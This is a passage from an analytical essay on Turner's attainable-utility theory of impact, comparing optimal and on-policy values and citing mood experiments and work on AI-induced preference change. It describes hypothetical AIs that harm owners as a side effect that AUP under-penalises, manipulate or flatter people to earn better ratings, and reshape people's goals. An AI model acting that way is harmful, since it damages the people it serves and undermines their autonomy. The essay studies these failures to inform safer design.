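The cheerful person's expected result is 0.15 × 1 + 0.85 × 10 = 8.65. Cheering up adds 37.35 under the anticipation reading and nothing under the capability reading. The gap is this large because texting the ex is disastrous, but a milder harm would still produce a gap. If the harm were only 5, the sad person's expected result would be 1.0, and cheering up would still add 7.65 to it and nothing to the best option.

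One reader asked Turner whether it would be a big deal if one of the three options disappeared. If the phone's battery dies, the person can't text anyone. If the other two options keep their relative odds, the probability of moping becomes 0.90/0.94, or about 0.957, and the probability of working becomes 0.04/0.94, or about 0.043. The expected result rises to 1.3/0.94, or about 1.38. The assumption about the odds matters little, since the result would be 1.36 if the person moped whenever they would have texted, and 1.90 if they worked. A dead battery gives the sad person about four fifths of what cheering up would give, although they are as sad as before and their best option is still worth 10.

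If the office closes instead, the two readings differ in the other direction.

| Event | Best option | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The sad person cheers up | 10 → 10 | −28.7 → 8.65 |
| The sad person can no longer text | 10 → 10 | −28.7 → 1.38 |
| The sad person can no longer work | 10 → 1 | −28.7 → −30.3 |
| The cheerful person can no longer work | 10 → 1 | 8.65 → 1 |

If the office closes, the sad person loses 9 under the capability reading but only 1.6 under the anticipation reading, because they were unlikely to work there anyway.

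The second row is an instance of a general rule. Taking an option away can never raise a maximum, so under the capability reading nobody benefits from losing a temptation. By the same measure, an AI that put a ruinous betting app on a sad person's phone would do no harm, because adding an option can never lower the maximum and the person could leave the app alone.

### Why the best result ignores the policy

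The result holds for any agent and any goal. Suppose an event changes an agent's policy from π₁ to π₂ and changes nothing else. The agent is still in state s with the same actions available, the world responds to each action with the same probabilities, and the discount factor is the same. For any reward function R, V*_R(s) is the highest V^π_R(s) among all possible policies, including π₁ and π₂. Each V^π_R(s) depends on what would happen if an agent followed π, which the event does not change. The highest of these values, V*_R(s), therefore stays the same.

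*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines optimal value in a wider setting, in which an agent's prospects may depend on its whole history. The optimal value is the supremum, or least upper bound, of the policies' values, which can exist even if no policy reaches it. The proof also works in this setting if the world responds to the person's later actions just as it would have without the event that cheered them up, such as a letter. This extra condition is needed because the event is part of the history.

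No set of auxiliary goals, however large, can solve this problem if the measure uses the person's optimal values, because those values stay the same when only the person's policy changes. The proof does not apply to Overman and Bayati's method, because that method accepts any kind of score. An overseer who scored actions by how the person was likely to spend the evening would give different scores for the two moods.

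Since V^π cannot exceed V*, the difference V* − V^π is how much value an agent loses through its own behaviour. It is 38.7 for the sad person and 1.35 for the cheerful one. An AI that is very good at its task loses almost nothing, so V^π and V* are nearly equal for that task. For people the difference is often large, and a change of mood alters it by changing V^π while V* stays the same.

The capability reading detects some of the results of a bad mood, but it detects them late. If the person texts the ex and the quarrel spoils the following months, V* drops because the best they can do in those months is now worse. Before the text, when someone could still have helped, V* was the same as on any other evening.

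### When mood limits what a person can do

The proof assumes that the event changes only the policy, but some moods may also change what the person can do. If someone is too depressed to get out of bed, they can't work, and the best result they can get is 1. Recovery raises it to 10, a gain of 9 under the capability reading. In a milder case, a sad person who tries to work might succeed half the time and mope otherwise. Trying is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5, so recovery adds 4.5.

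In these versions, mood is part of the state, along with the phone and the office, and V* can differ between states. Turner's version describes the same person on the same evening, but mood is part of the agent and affects only the choice among options. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019) raises the same problem for reinforcement learning in general. In its example, a system processes its input before a neural network uses the result to predict Q*. The processing can be treated as part of the agent or the environment, and Q* will generally differ between the two. There may be many such boundaries, including some the researchers don't know about. The paper therefore replaces the usual value functions with weaker conditions that hold wherever the boundary lies.

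What a person could do depends on where we draw the boundary between agent and environment. If everything that shapes a person's choices counts as environment, including mood, habits and temperament, the agent has only one policy left. A maximum over one policy is that policy's value, so V* equals V^π and the two readings coincide. If instead every sequence of muscle movements counts as something the person could do, then the person could open a stranger's safe, because some sequence of turns of the dial opens it. The everyday sense of "could" lies between these extremes, and Turner seems right that, in this sense, a person with ordinary sadness could still work. Experiments are needed to tell whether real low moods remove options or only make them less likely to be chosen.

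Sadness is also unpleasant in itself, whatever the person does that evening. To include this, let the reward be 1 for each cheerful day, with γ = 0.9, which again requires mood to be part of the state. Someone who is cheerful and stays so has a value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Someone who is sad today but could be cheerful by tomorrow if they called a friend and went for a run has an optimal value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. If they will actually call nobody and stay sad, their on-policy value is 0. The capability reading now gives a loss, but only of 1 instead of 10, because it counts only the one day they would be sad under the best plan.

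### AUP's score for a change of mood

AUP tracks the AI's own abilities, which its owner's mood hardly affects. Suppose a household robot can answer its owner's questions politely, or rudely and a little faster. A rude answer leaves the owner sad for weeks. The robot can still arrange flowers, wash windows and carry boxes as well as before, so the penalty is zero with the three auxiliary goals from the vase room.

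A designer who saw this coming might replace those goals with one that pays 1 for every step on which the owner is cheerful. With γ = 0.996, the most the robot could earn is 250. Suppose it could restore the owner's mood in five steps if it tried. Upsetting the owner then lowers the optimal value by

1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ = 4.96,

and the scaled penalty is 4.96/250, or about 0.02. With λ = 0.67, the weight in the gridworld experiments, the robot loses about 0.013 of reward. It will be rude whenever the time saved is worth more than that, and in the vase room the short route saved 0.2. Afterwards it has no reason to comfort the owner, because its task reward doesn't mention the owner's mood. If nobody else steps in and the owner stays sad, the loss on this goal is the full 250, fifty times what the penalty reflects.

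As in the off-switch example, the cause is that the auxiliary value is calculated as if the robot will go on to pursue the auxiliary goal. Forecasting several idle steps, as Turner and colleagues did for the switch, doesn't help because after nine idle steps the owner is still sad, the robot could still cheer them up in five, and the penalty is still about 0.02. A longer forecast would help only if the owner did something in the meantime that the robot couldn't repair, such as texting the ex.

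As a result, the better an AI is at managing people's feelings, the less AUP discourages it from hurting them. A robot that had no way to comfort its owner would incur a scaled penalty of 1 for causing a lasting upset, enough to deter it from almost any rudeness. A robot that could restore the owner's mood in a single step would incur a penalty of 0.004.

Turner thought AUP would respond indirectly to people's reactions, though he wasn't discussing sadness. He argued that people who dislike what an AI does are more likely to switch it off, which would change nearly all of its auxiliary values. He expected this effect to be fairly strong, and it might well protect an owner who gets angry. But an owner who is too listless to complain, or who doesn't realise that the robot is the cause, is no more likely to switch it off.

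The second argument is about motive. When a reader objected that an AI could kill someone without gaining any power, Turner asked why it would want to, since killing is mostly useful to an AI when it brings power. That is a reasonable answer for deliberate harm, but the rude robot upsets people as a side effect of saving time, just as the other robot broke the vase.

### Impact as a surprise about one's own future

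Turner's solution in *The Gears of Impact* was to redefine attainable utility, when it describes people, as a prediction of what a person will do and what they will get (the anticipation reading). He wrote that a version based on "could" would be closer to an optimal value function, while people actually seem to use an on-policy prediction. He kept the older meaning, V*, for reinforcement learning, so the term covers two different quantities in his work.

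Felt impact, he added, corresponds to the temporal-difference (TD) error, a quantity that many learning algorithms use to correct their predictions:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

V(s) is what the agent expected a moment ago, r is the reward it has just received, and V(s′) is what it expects now that it is in state s′. If things turn out as expected, δ is zero.

In *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) explains the TD error as the difference between expectation and discovery. In his example, a mouse hears a sound and then unexpectedly gets a piece of cheese worth 1. The mouse expected nothing, so the TD error δ is 1, and the mouse raises the value it attaches to the sound by that amount. The next time, the surprise comes with the sound instead of the cheese. People likewise tend to feel the impact of a promotion more when they hear about it than when the first larger payment arrives.

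Suppose the sad person's mood changes instantly, so that r = 0 and discounting doesn't matter. Then δ = 8.65 − (−28.7) = 37.35. If the formula uses optimal values instead, δ = 10 − 10 = 0.

The size of the error, δ, depends on what the person already expected. Someone who thought they had a 20% chance of cheering up before the evening would have started with an expected value of 0.2 × 8.65 + 0.8 × (−28.7), or −21.23. If they do cheer up, δ is 29.88. If they don't, δ is −7.47, a small disappointment. Weighted by their probabilities, the two cancel. An agent with accurate beliefs can't expect to be impacted on average, because its starting estimate already includes any change it expects.

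Attention also affects how bad a loss feels. In another of Turner's examples, a plan falls through, and the loss shrinks once the person notices a different plan that is nearly as good. Suppose rain cancels a hike worth 10 and the person can think only of staying at home, worth 2, so δ = −8. Then they remember a friend's invitation, worth 9, so δ = +7. The two prediction errors add up to −1, which is also the change in the value of the best available option. Here the capability reading gives the right total from the start, and the prediction errors describe how the person felt along the way.

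In February 2020, Turner was 95% confident that the theory describes how people feel impacted. The sadness example alone can't support that much confidence, since becoming cheerful is pleasant and the pleasure might explain why the change feels like a big deal. Better evidence is the worry he had described to a reader about losing the part of his mind that motivates him. Such a loss might be painless and would leave every option open, yet the prospect disturbed him.

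The formula also doesn't specify what r stands for in a person. De Font-Reaulx explains that some researchers identify reward with innate signals, such as those from food and injury, and others with achieving acquired goals, such as proving a theorem. He proposes that the innate signals are only evidence about a further quantity that the mind tries to maximise. Turner's theory is about getting what one wants, so it fits more easily with the view that reward is achieving goals. If reward is an innate signal, a better mood could itself count as a reward, and impact would have more to do with pleasure than with a person's prospects.

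### From felt impact to a penalty

Even if Turner is right about people, the TD error would make a poor penalty for an AI. A reader pointed out that an optimal agent in a world without chance never changes its beliefs, so by this definition nothing it does counts as having an impact on it. Turner agreed and added that chance doesn't help, because the errors then average to zero. Using the person's surprise instead of the AI's has a similar flaw, because an owner who has learned to expect rudeness every morning is no longer surprised by it, even though their evenings are no better.

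The designer can solve this problem with a baseline, by comparing the person's on-policy value after the AI's action with their on-policy value after the AI does nothing. If the polite robot's owner would be cheerful and the rude robot's owner sad, the difference is 37.35, whether or not anyone expected the sadness.

Under the anticipation reading, an option that the person will certainly never use adds nothing to the expected result, however good it is. Another reader wondered what happens to things like money, whose worth lies largely in what their owner could do with them. The expected result includes part of that worth, because it covers rare occasions. If savings worth 100 in an emergency have a one in twenty chance of being needed, they add 5. But if the sad person's chance of working were zero instead of 0.04, an AI could close the office for good without changing the expected result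 for that mood. Under the capability reading, that would be a loss of 9, which seems the better answer for anyone who hopes the sadness will pass.

### Reasonable beliefs about one's own choices

Turner's account relies on people having reasonable beliefs about what they will do and how events will affect their later decisions. "No one knows how to formalize that kind of reasoning," he wrote, so he left it as a black box.

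In a textbook problem, the policy π is a table that the programmer can read, and V^π can be calculated from it. A person has no such table, and the same brain makes both the forecast and the choice. Researchers call agents like this "embedded" because they are part of the world they reason about. Turner called attainable utility an on-policy prediction, "whatever that means in the embedded context".

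One difficulty with the on-policy value is that a forecast of it can be self-fulfilling. Suppose the person has the cheerful probabilities if they expect a productive evening and the sad ones if they expect a wasted one. They will then be right whether they predict 8.65 or −28.7. Since both predictions would be accurate, the on-policy value has no single answer until something other than accuracy determines which prediction is reasonable. The optimal value is 10 in either case because it doesn't depend on what the person will do.

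A second difficulty arises when the person is certain that they will mope. To compare working with moping, they have to ask what would happen if they worked. But they give working a probability of zero, and the usual formula for conditional probability would require dividing by it. A programmer can set the action from outside and see what follows, but someone deciding how to spend their own evening can't, although people seem to make the comparison without trouble.

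Learning from experience partly avoids both problems. A TD learner needs no theory of its own choices, because it follows its policy, records what happens and corrects its predictions. Someone who has been through many sad evenings can learn in much the same way. But rare disasters can take a long time to show up. If a person has a 6% chance of texting their ex on each sad evening, there is about a 54% chance (0.94¹⁰) that they won't have done it after ten. They would then estimate the value of a sad evening at about 1.38, when it is really −28.7. Experience also helps little in new situations, such as living with a new kind of AI.

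The gap is more serious for a theory of what people feel than for the design of a penalty. An AI that predicts its owner's evening is predicting somebody else, so it can treat the owner's policy as a fact about the world and estimate it from behaviour. Some circularity remains, because the owner's choices depend on what the AI does next and perhaps on what it tells them about its forecast. The AI would also need to know how much a change of mood affects what people do, and Turner's probabilities for the sad evening were only an illustration.

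## Experiments on mood and abandoned goals

Turner gave probabilities to seven claims about impact. He put 65% on some version of AUP solving the problem of side effects for a very wide range of real tasks, at least for AI systems less capable than people. He was most confident, at 95%, that attainable utility describes how people feel impacted, but he based this mainly on introspection. Psychologists have tested something close to this claim by asking people how they feel while they win and lose money.

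### Happiness during a gambling game

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, gave 26 people £20 each and had them choose 150 times, in a brain scanner, between a guaranteed amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. After every two or three choices, the participants moved a slider to show how happy they were at that moment, which the researchers converted to a score from 0 to 100. The participants finished with £28.51 on average but were no happier. Their mean rating was 60 at the start and 54 at the end, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

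Recent events predicted the ratings much better than total earnings did. The researchers fitted this equation to each person's answers:

Happiness_t = w₀ + w₁ Σ γ^(t−j) CR_j + w₂ Σ γ^(t−j) EV_j + w₃ Σ γ^(t−j) RPE_j,

where each sum runs over the choices j made so far. CR is the certain amount, if the person chose it. EV is the average value of the gamble, if the person chose that instead. RPE, the reward prediction error, is what the gamble paid minus its average value. Here γ is a forgetting factor, and at its mean of 0.61 a pound won five choices ago has about 8% of the effect of a pound won now. On average the equation accounted for 47% of the variation in a person's ratings. All three weights were positive, and the weight on prediction errors was larger than the weight on expected values.

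In one further experiment, 22 people played with their earnings always on the screen, to test whether people had simply been reporting how much they thought they had earned. The pattern stayed the same. In another, 21 people played a version that hid the results of half the gambles. Choosing a gamble with a good average payoff made them happier even when they never learned how it turned out. This fits Turner's theory well, since only what they expected to get had improved.

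The researchers also put a shorter version into a phone game, where 18,420 unpaid players gave more than 200,000 ratings. They split the players into 92 groups, and the three weights were positive in every group.

### Replications and a contrary result

Vanhasbroeck, Devos and colleagues (2021), in *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being*, repeated the laboratory experiment with 50 people and a plan registered in advance. The equation accounted for 54% of the variation. Their average weights, for each euro and on a happiness scale from 0 to 1, were 0.14 for certain amounts, 0.06 for expected values and 0.15 for prediction errors. These weights give the immediate effect of a single choice:

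| Event | Calculation | Change, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a certain €0.15 | 0.14 × 0.15 | +2.1 |
| Gambles on €0.40 or nothing, wins €0.40 | 0.06 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.20 | +4.2 |
| Gambles on €0.40 or nothing, gets nothing | 0.06 × 0.20 − 0.15 × 0.20 | −1.8 |
| Gambles on losing €0.40 or nothing, loses nothing | −0.06 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.20 | +1.8 |

In the last two rows the person's money is unchanged, and the feeling depends on what else might have happened.

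When the researchers compared the equation with eight alternatives in the replication, it was the best description of only 26% of the participants. For another 20%, a simpler model that counted winnings and ignored expectations did best. A version of the equation with an extra term for the gap between the actual outcome and the best possible one did slightly better overall. This does not clearly support the capability reading, because getting the best possible outcome often took luck. V* assumes that the person makes the best choice, but it averages over luck.

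The results of newer gambling studies mostly match the original. In *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues had 1,142 people play, including 116 patients with affective disorders. With a term added for gradual drift in mood, the equation accounted for 47% to 69% of the variation in mood in the four groups, and prediction errors again outweighed expected values. The researchers also separated the symptoms specific to depression from those it shares with anxiety, and found that people with more of the depression-specific symptoms reacted less to prediction errors, both in the general samples and among the patients. The correlations were small (about −0.2 for the patients), but they suggest that the same change in prospects may affect mood less in someone who is depressed.

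The main contrary evidence comes from Carrillo, Benhamou and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood*. Their volunteers did a lottery, a general-knowledge quiz or a set of puzzles, and rated their mood on every trial. Across all three tasks combined, the best model used outcomes but not expected values. In the lottery, it beat a straight line through time for only 54% of people. Recent outcomes also correlated more strongly with mood than recent prediction errors, at 0.21 against 0.14 in the quiz. The researchers had to estimate expectations in the quiz and the puzzles, and poor estimates would make expectations look unimportant. But the lottery needed no such estimates, and outcomes still had the higher correlation there (0.08 against 0.06).

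In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) used a task in which the size of a reward and its probability varied independently. People had to learn the probability, and their happiness followed their errors about it, not the size of the reward. If impact were a change in expected value, the same surprise should feel bigger when the prize is larger. These experiments suggest that expectations affect mood, but they don't show that mood reflects the value of what people expect to get.

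### Happiness as prediction error

*A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Daswani and Leike, 2015) turned the idea into a definition four years before Turner's posts. It defines an agent's happiness at each step as its temporal-difference (TD) error, calculated from the agent's own value estimates. The paper splits this error into "payout" (how the reward compares with the expected reward) and "good news" (how the outlook has changed). In its example, Mary gets a free drink on a plane and then hears that the engines have failed. The drink is a small positive payout, but the news is terrible, so she is unhappy overall. If she had expected a crash all along, the announcement would have changed her outlook little, and she would have been glad of the drink.

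Daswani and Leike prove a result that bears directly on the two readings of attainable utility. An agent that judges its situation by V* while following some other policy has an average happiness of zero or less. The coin-tossing walker in the maze shows why. By the optimal value, the junction is worth 0.9. A correct turn leaves the walker where it expected to be, so δ = 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0. A wrong turn leads to the dead end, which is worth 0.81, so δ = 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171. The average is about −0.086, and neither turn makes the walker happy. If the walker judges by its own policy instead, the junction is worth 0.756. A correct turn then gives +0.144, a wrong turn gives −0.144, and the average is zero.

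The two readings therefore predict different feelings. Someone who judged life by V* could be pleasantly surprised by luck but never by their own good behaviour, because they would already expect to behave perfectly. People seem pleased when they are more disciplined than they expected, which favours V^π.

Daswani and Leike tested their definition on gambling data from 17,658 of the phone players, but the data can hardly settle the matter. Their model assumes that a player expects the certain amount or the gamble's average, whichever is higher. This is the value of the best choice, or V* for a single trial. The 2014 equation uses the option the player chose, so the two differ only when someone picks the option with the lower average. The average correlation with reported happiness was 0.56 for Daswani and Leike's model, 0.60 for the 2014 equation, and 0.59 for a model that simply added up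 winnings. They call the comparison inconclusive because the average reward was close to zero, which made a surprise almost the same thing as a win.

A direct test of Turner's claim would change what people are likely to do without changing their options, as happens when the sad person cheers up. *Common psychiatric treatments alter affective dynamics* (Dercon, Huys and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that came fairly close. Its 935 participants had to learn which symbol in each of three pairs was more often correct. The researchers taught about half of them, chosen at random, to step back from their emotional reactions. Everyone had the same choices, yet happiness declined more slowly over the session in the trained group. This shows that feelings can change while options stay the same, but not that expected results were the reason, since the training targeted the feelings themselves.

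In the same study, the baseline (the constant w₀ in the equation) was about 4.4 points lower for each standard deviation increase in symptoms of anxiety and depression. A person who has been sad for weeks would differ from a cheerful one mostly in that constant, which the equation does not derive from prediction errors.

### Mood as a record of one's own actions

Some rival theories tie mood to how well a person is acting. In reinforcement learning, the advantage of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s), the value of taking action a in situation s minus the value of the situation itself. If mood is a running sum of recent advantages, with older ones fading, then a good mood is a sign that a learner's recent changes of behaviour are working and that it should go further in the same direction.

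For the sad person, whose evening had an expected value of −28.7, working has an advantage of 10 − (−28.7) = 38.7. If advantage is measured against the best option instead, working has an advantage of 10 − 10 = 0, and every other option has a negative advantage. A running sum of these advantages could never rise above zero, so nobody would ever be in a good mood. This theory therefore also needs on-policy values. The results of Carrillo and colleagues mildly support the theory, because mood followed outcomes more closely in the quiz and the puzzles, where people felt responsible for the result, than in the lottery. But the tasks also differed in other ways, such as whether the feedback was money or a right answer.

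Carrillo and colleagues have also proposed that mood follows the average of reward minus effort. This average differs from prediction error when rewards are steadily good. Someone who receives 5 every day soon expects it, so their prediction error falls to zero while their average reward stays at 5. Daswani and Leike cite studies in which lottery winners and accident victims drifted back towards their earlier happiness, as prediction error would imply. A gambling session is too short to test for such a drift.

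In *The affective gradient hypothesis*, Shenhav proposes that feelings are the only values there are, and that people act to reach states they expect to feel good in. He rejects the assumption, shared by these theories, that the mind calculates values first and that feelings then reflect them. If he is right, "what I expect to get" already means "how I expect to feel", and Turner's theory is hard to distinguish from the view that people care about their future moods.

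### Letting go of a goal

*Adaptive Self-Regulation of Unattainable Goals*, published in 2003 by the psychologist Carsten Wrosch and colleagues, used a questionnaire about what people usually do when they have to stop pursuing an important goal. Some items ask how easily they reduce their effort and commitment, and others ask how readily they find new goals. The researchers gave it to 115 undergraduates, 120 younger and older adults, and 45 parents, some of whom had a child with cancer. People who let go more easily tended to have higher well-being, as did people who found new goals more readily.

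*Goal Adjustment Capacities and Quality of Life*, a 2020 review by Meaghan Barlow, Wrosch and Jennifer McGrath, combined 31 samples and found only weak links between goal adjustment and quality of life. The average correlation was about 0.1 for letting go of goals and about 0.2 for taking up new ones, which corresponds to roughly 1% and 4% of the variation in quality of life.

Suppose a runner with a ruined knee still hopes to win a marathon, a goal worth 100 to her. No policy can achieve it, so V* for that goal is zero both before and after she gives up. As long as she believes she has a 10% chance of winning each race, she expects 10 and gets nothing, so every race brings a prediction error of −10. When she gives up, she loses that hope once, and the disappointments end. She also has more time, and if she uses it to coach, she gets more from her other goals. The optimal values of those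 goals don't rise, because the best use of her time always included coaching, but she gains under the anticipation reading.

This explanation works only if she was too hopeful. A runner who knew she had no chance of winning would have no prediction errors to escape, so any relief would have to come from the freed time or from no longer wanting to win. If it came from no longer wanting to win, it would matter whether one counts her old goal or her new ones, which is a separate problem.

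The correlations don't distinguish between these explanations, and they may not reflect an effect of giving up at all. Contented people may find it easier to let go of goals, and money or good friends may make it easier both to be contented and to let go. The questionnaire compares people with different habits, so it doesn't record whether anyone felt better after abandoning a particular goal. Researchers can't ethically make people's goals fail at random, but they could follow the same people from before a setback to well after it and measure what those people expect at each stage.

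### Why a safe AI shouldn't simply protect feelings

People who come to expect bad treatment are no longer surprised by it, which was one reason not to use surprise as a penalty. Rutledge and colleagues give an example that shows another reason. When an airline has to announce a one-hour delay, their model predicts that first warning of a 50% chance of a six-hour delay will leave the average passenger happier than if nobody had said anything.

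The weights from the replication can illustrate this, if we pretend that an hour's delay feels like losing a euro. The plane leaves an hour late with or without the warning. Without it, the delay is a surprise of −1 and lowers mood by 0.15 × 1, or 15 points. With it, passengers expect to lose three hours but lose only one, a surprise of +2. Their mood changes by 0.06 × (−3) + 0.15 × 2 = +0.12, a gain of 12 points.

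An AI that had to avoid upsetting people could also learn to keep their expectations low. It would have less reason to be careful with depressed people, if their moods react less to bad news. Comparing people's on-policy values with and without the AI's action, as in the previous section, avoids both problems. The warning then counts as an impact only if it changes what the passengers do, for instance if some of them go home before the plane leaves.

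## A person whose goals are changed

Sad people act differently but still want the same things. The pill in Turner's example, which makes murder seem acceptable, changes what a person wants, so anyone measuring its impact has to choose whether to use the person's goals from before or after taking it.

Suppose a man wants the people around him to be safe (goal A). A pill then makes him want his aunt's house as soon as possible, and he no longer minds how he gets it (goal B). His health, money and opportunities are the same as before.

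| | Before the pill | After the pill |
|---|---|---|
| Goal he pursues | A | B |
| Best possible result for A | 10 | 10 |
| Expected result for A | 8 | 1 |
| Best possible result for B | 12 | 12 |
| Expected result for B | 3 | 9 |
| Expected result for his current goal | 8 | 9 |

Under the capability reading, the pill has no impact judged by either goal. The man could still leave everyone in peace, and an event that changes only a person's policy leaves V* the same, as with sadness. Under the anticipation reading, the pill is a loss of 7 judged by A and a gain of 6 judged by B. If we use whichever goal he has at the time, the value goes from 8 to 9, an apparent gain of 1.

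That last gain means little, because utilities for different goals have no common scale. If we halve every value for B, the man's choices don't change, but his result after the pill is now 4.5 and the gain of 1 becomes a loss of 3.5. If we instead multiply the original values by ten, the gain is 82. Rescaling A would change the size of the loss on A, but it would still be a loss. Dividing each result by the best possible one doesn't help much. His score then falls from 0.80 to 0.75, so the pill looks slightly harmful, but a pill that made him want only to sit in a chair would give him a perfect score.

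Turner's formula for felt impact, the temporal-difference error, has the same gap. It subtracts an old expectation from a new one, which makes sense only if both refer to the same goal. The formula can explain why the prospect of the pill horrifies people, since they judge it by their current goals, but it can't give a number for the moment when the goal changes.

The pill does affect the aunt's own abilities, because her nephew is part of her environment, which now responds differently to what she does. If the best she could achieve was 10 when her nephew was harmless, and is 6 now that she has to change the locks and watch what she eats, the capability reading gives her a loss of 4 before he has committed any crime. A measure that tracked everyone's abilities would therefore catch some changes of goal through their effects on other people, but it would miss a pianist who comes to prefer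 watching videos alone.

### A prisoner who no longer wants to leave

Political philosophers have given good reasons for ignoring changes of goal. In a 1958 essay, Isaiah Berlin distinguished negative liberty, the absence of obstacles, from positive liberty, control over one's own life. He objected to measuring freedom by what a person wants, because a prisoner could then become free by ceasing to want to leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) quotes his comparison with a man who gets rid of the pain in a wounded leg by cutting off the leg.

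Suppose the prisoner wants to walk in the hills, a goal on which the best he can do is 0. He gives up on the hills and takes up chess, on which he can reach 6 in his cell. Measured by his current goal, his ability has risen from 0 to 6, though the door has stayed locked. Defenders of negative liberty avoid this result by defining freedom as not being prevented from doing anything one *might* want to do. In the terms used here, they keep hill walking on the list at 0, whether or not the prisoner still thinks about it.

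The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who have lived in poverty for a long time often adjust their desires to what seems possible, so their satisfaction can hide how little they have. He proposed looking instead at their capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be. The capability reading of attainable utility is also about options, but V* is only the best result for a single goal, whereas Sen was concerned with the range of lives open to a person. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) extends his criticism to AI systems that shape the preferences they then satisfy. It argues that satisfying an induced preference isn't the same as flourishing, and that people also need to be able to refuse, to leave and to revise their goals.

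These arguments matter for AI design. Suppose an AI runs the prison and earns reward according to how well the inmates can achieve whatever goals they have at the time. Teaching a prisoner to love chess may be much easier than getting him released. If the AI is instead rewarded for a fixed list of abilities, it gains nothing by persuading him to stop wanting to go to the hills, and it has to open the door to earn the reward.

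But a fixed list of abilities doesn't penalise the AI for talking him out of wanting the hills either. Even if the AI does this only to keep the corridor quiet, his best possible results stay the same, so the penalty is zero. The Encyclopedia points out that brainwashing can also remove desires, and a measure based on V* can't distinguish brainwashing from a prisoner's own decision to make peace with his situation. The measure also wouldn't show anything wrong if the door later opened and he stayed inside, because his best result for the hills would rise while his expected result remained 0.

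Contentment isn't always a symptom of oppression. Stoics and Buddhists have long recommended wanting less, and a runner with a ruined knee may be better off once she stops hoping to win a marathon. To distinguish such cases from brainwashing, a measure has to take account of the change of goal and evaluate it by some standard.

### Which goals should count

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) set out the choice mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They write θ for a person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and R_θ for the rewards the person would assign in that state. An AI's actions can change θ as well as the outside world, so designers have to decide which θ to use when rating each step.

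In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. With his original preferences, Bob rates each showing at −100. The first showing converts him, after which he rates further ones at +100. If doing nothing is worth 0, an AI that shows him theories for three steps earns:

- −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, if Bob's preferences at each step do the rating
- −300, if his original preferences do
- +300, if his final preferences do.

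The case for using Bob's old goals is that the AI had no part in forming them, so it can't raise its score by giving him new preferences that are easier to satisfy. But people also change their minds for good reasons. Charlie, another of the paper's characters, uses a therapy chatbot that learned what he approved of at the start. If he approved of unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would have come to doubt them on his own. Carroll and colleagues call this "lock-in". *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises the same worry about society, arguing that systems strongly aligned with historical preferences become more outdated as the world changes.

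An AI that serves a person's old goals may still change that person's goals. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he does nothing about it. If he became one, he would hate it, which is scored as −10 per step. An AI that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he was.

The argument for judging by a person's new goals is that the person must live with the result and often knows more than before. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her eventual satisfaction might find that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to diet. Alice would end up truly satisfied, like the prisoner with his chessboard, but without the help she asked for. Carroll and colleagues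 argue that the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings comes close to judging by new goals, because people rate an answer after it has affected them. A chatbot can therefore earn good ratings by flattering people or hiding information.

A designer could also require both sets of goals to agree. Carroll and colleagues call a policy unambiguously desirable if it does at least as well as inaction by every θ the person could reach:

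E[ Σ R_θ | π ] ≥ E[ Σ R_θ | inaction ], for every θ.

Their proposed standard, ParetoUD, chooses among the policies that pass this test. It excludes a policy if another passing policy does better by at least one θ and no worse by any other. The pill fails because it leaves the person 7 worse off by goal A, however much better off they are by goal B. A course of lessons might pass if both the pupil and the later graduate would be glad of it. But every self the person might become has a veto, so the AI may be able to do very little. Doing nothing always passes, and in Bob's case it is the only option that does. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) object that this standard would often recommend inaction in real settings.

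The remaining option is to ask what the person would endorse on reflection. Before the pill, the man would surely reject the change. Afterwards he might reflect at length and find nothing wrong with it, so the standard needs a rule about which reflection counts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Christman looks at how a desire came about. A desire is the person's own if they reached it by weighing real alternatives, rather than through manipulation or deceit. This test rules out a desire caused by a pill slipped into the man's tea, but it would allow the same view of murder if he had reasoned his way to it, because it ignores what the desire is for.

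Berlin distrusted appeals to what people would want if they were wiser, since dictators had used them to justify coercion in the name of a "true self". An AI that calculated its owner's reflective preferences and acted on them over the owner's objections would invite the same suspicion. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that when people's moral judgements shift over time, designers should follow legitimate changes, such as those that come from more careful deliberation, and may ignore others. Telling them apart is difficult in practice, because designers have to understand what caused a change, and a record of someone's choices may not show that.

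Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards in all. The table shows what each implies for Bob if he starts unconverted and the AI has at least three steps.

| Standard | Preferences that rate each step | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those Bob has at that step | Converts him |
| Final reward | Those he ends up with | Converts him |
| Initial reward | Those he started with | Leaves him alone |
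| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had without the AI | Leaves him alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those he has at that step, with no influence on them allowed | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | Those he has now, ignoring later steps | Leaves him alone |
| Privileged reward | One set that designers consider correct | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | Every set he could come to have | Leaves him alone |

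Several of these standards do well only because Bob starts with sensible views. If he starts as a believer, an AI that serves his initial preferences keeps showing him theories and converts him again if he recovers. Carroll and colleagues find that every standard either allows objectionable influence in some example or is impractically cautious. They also point out that the same numbers could fit a different story in which the influence seems desirable. Working out mathematically what a standard implies therefore doesn't establish which standard is right.

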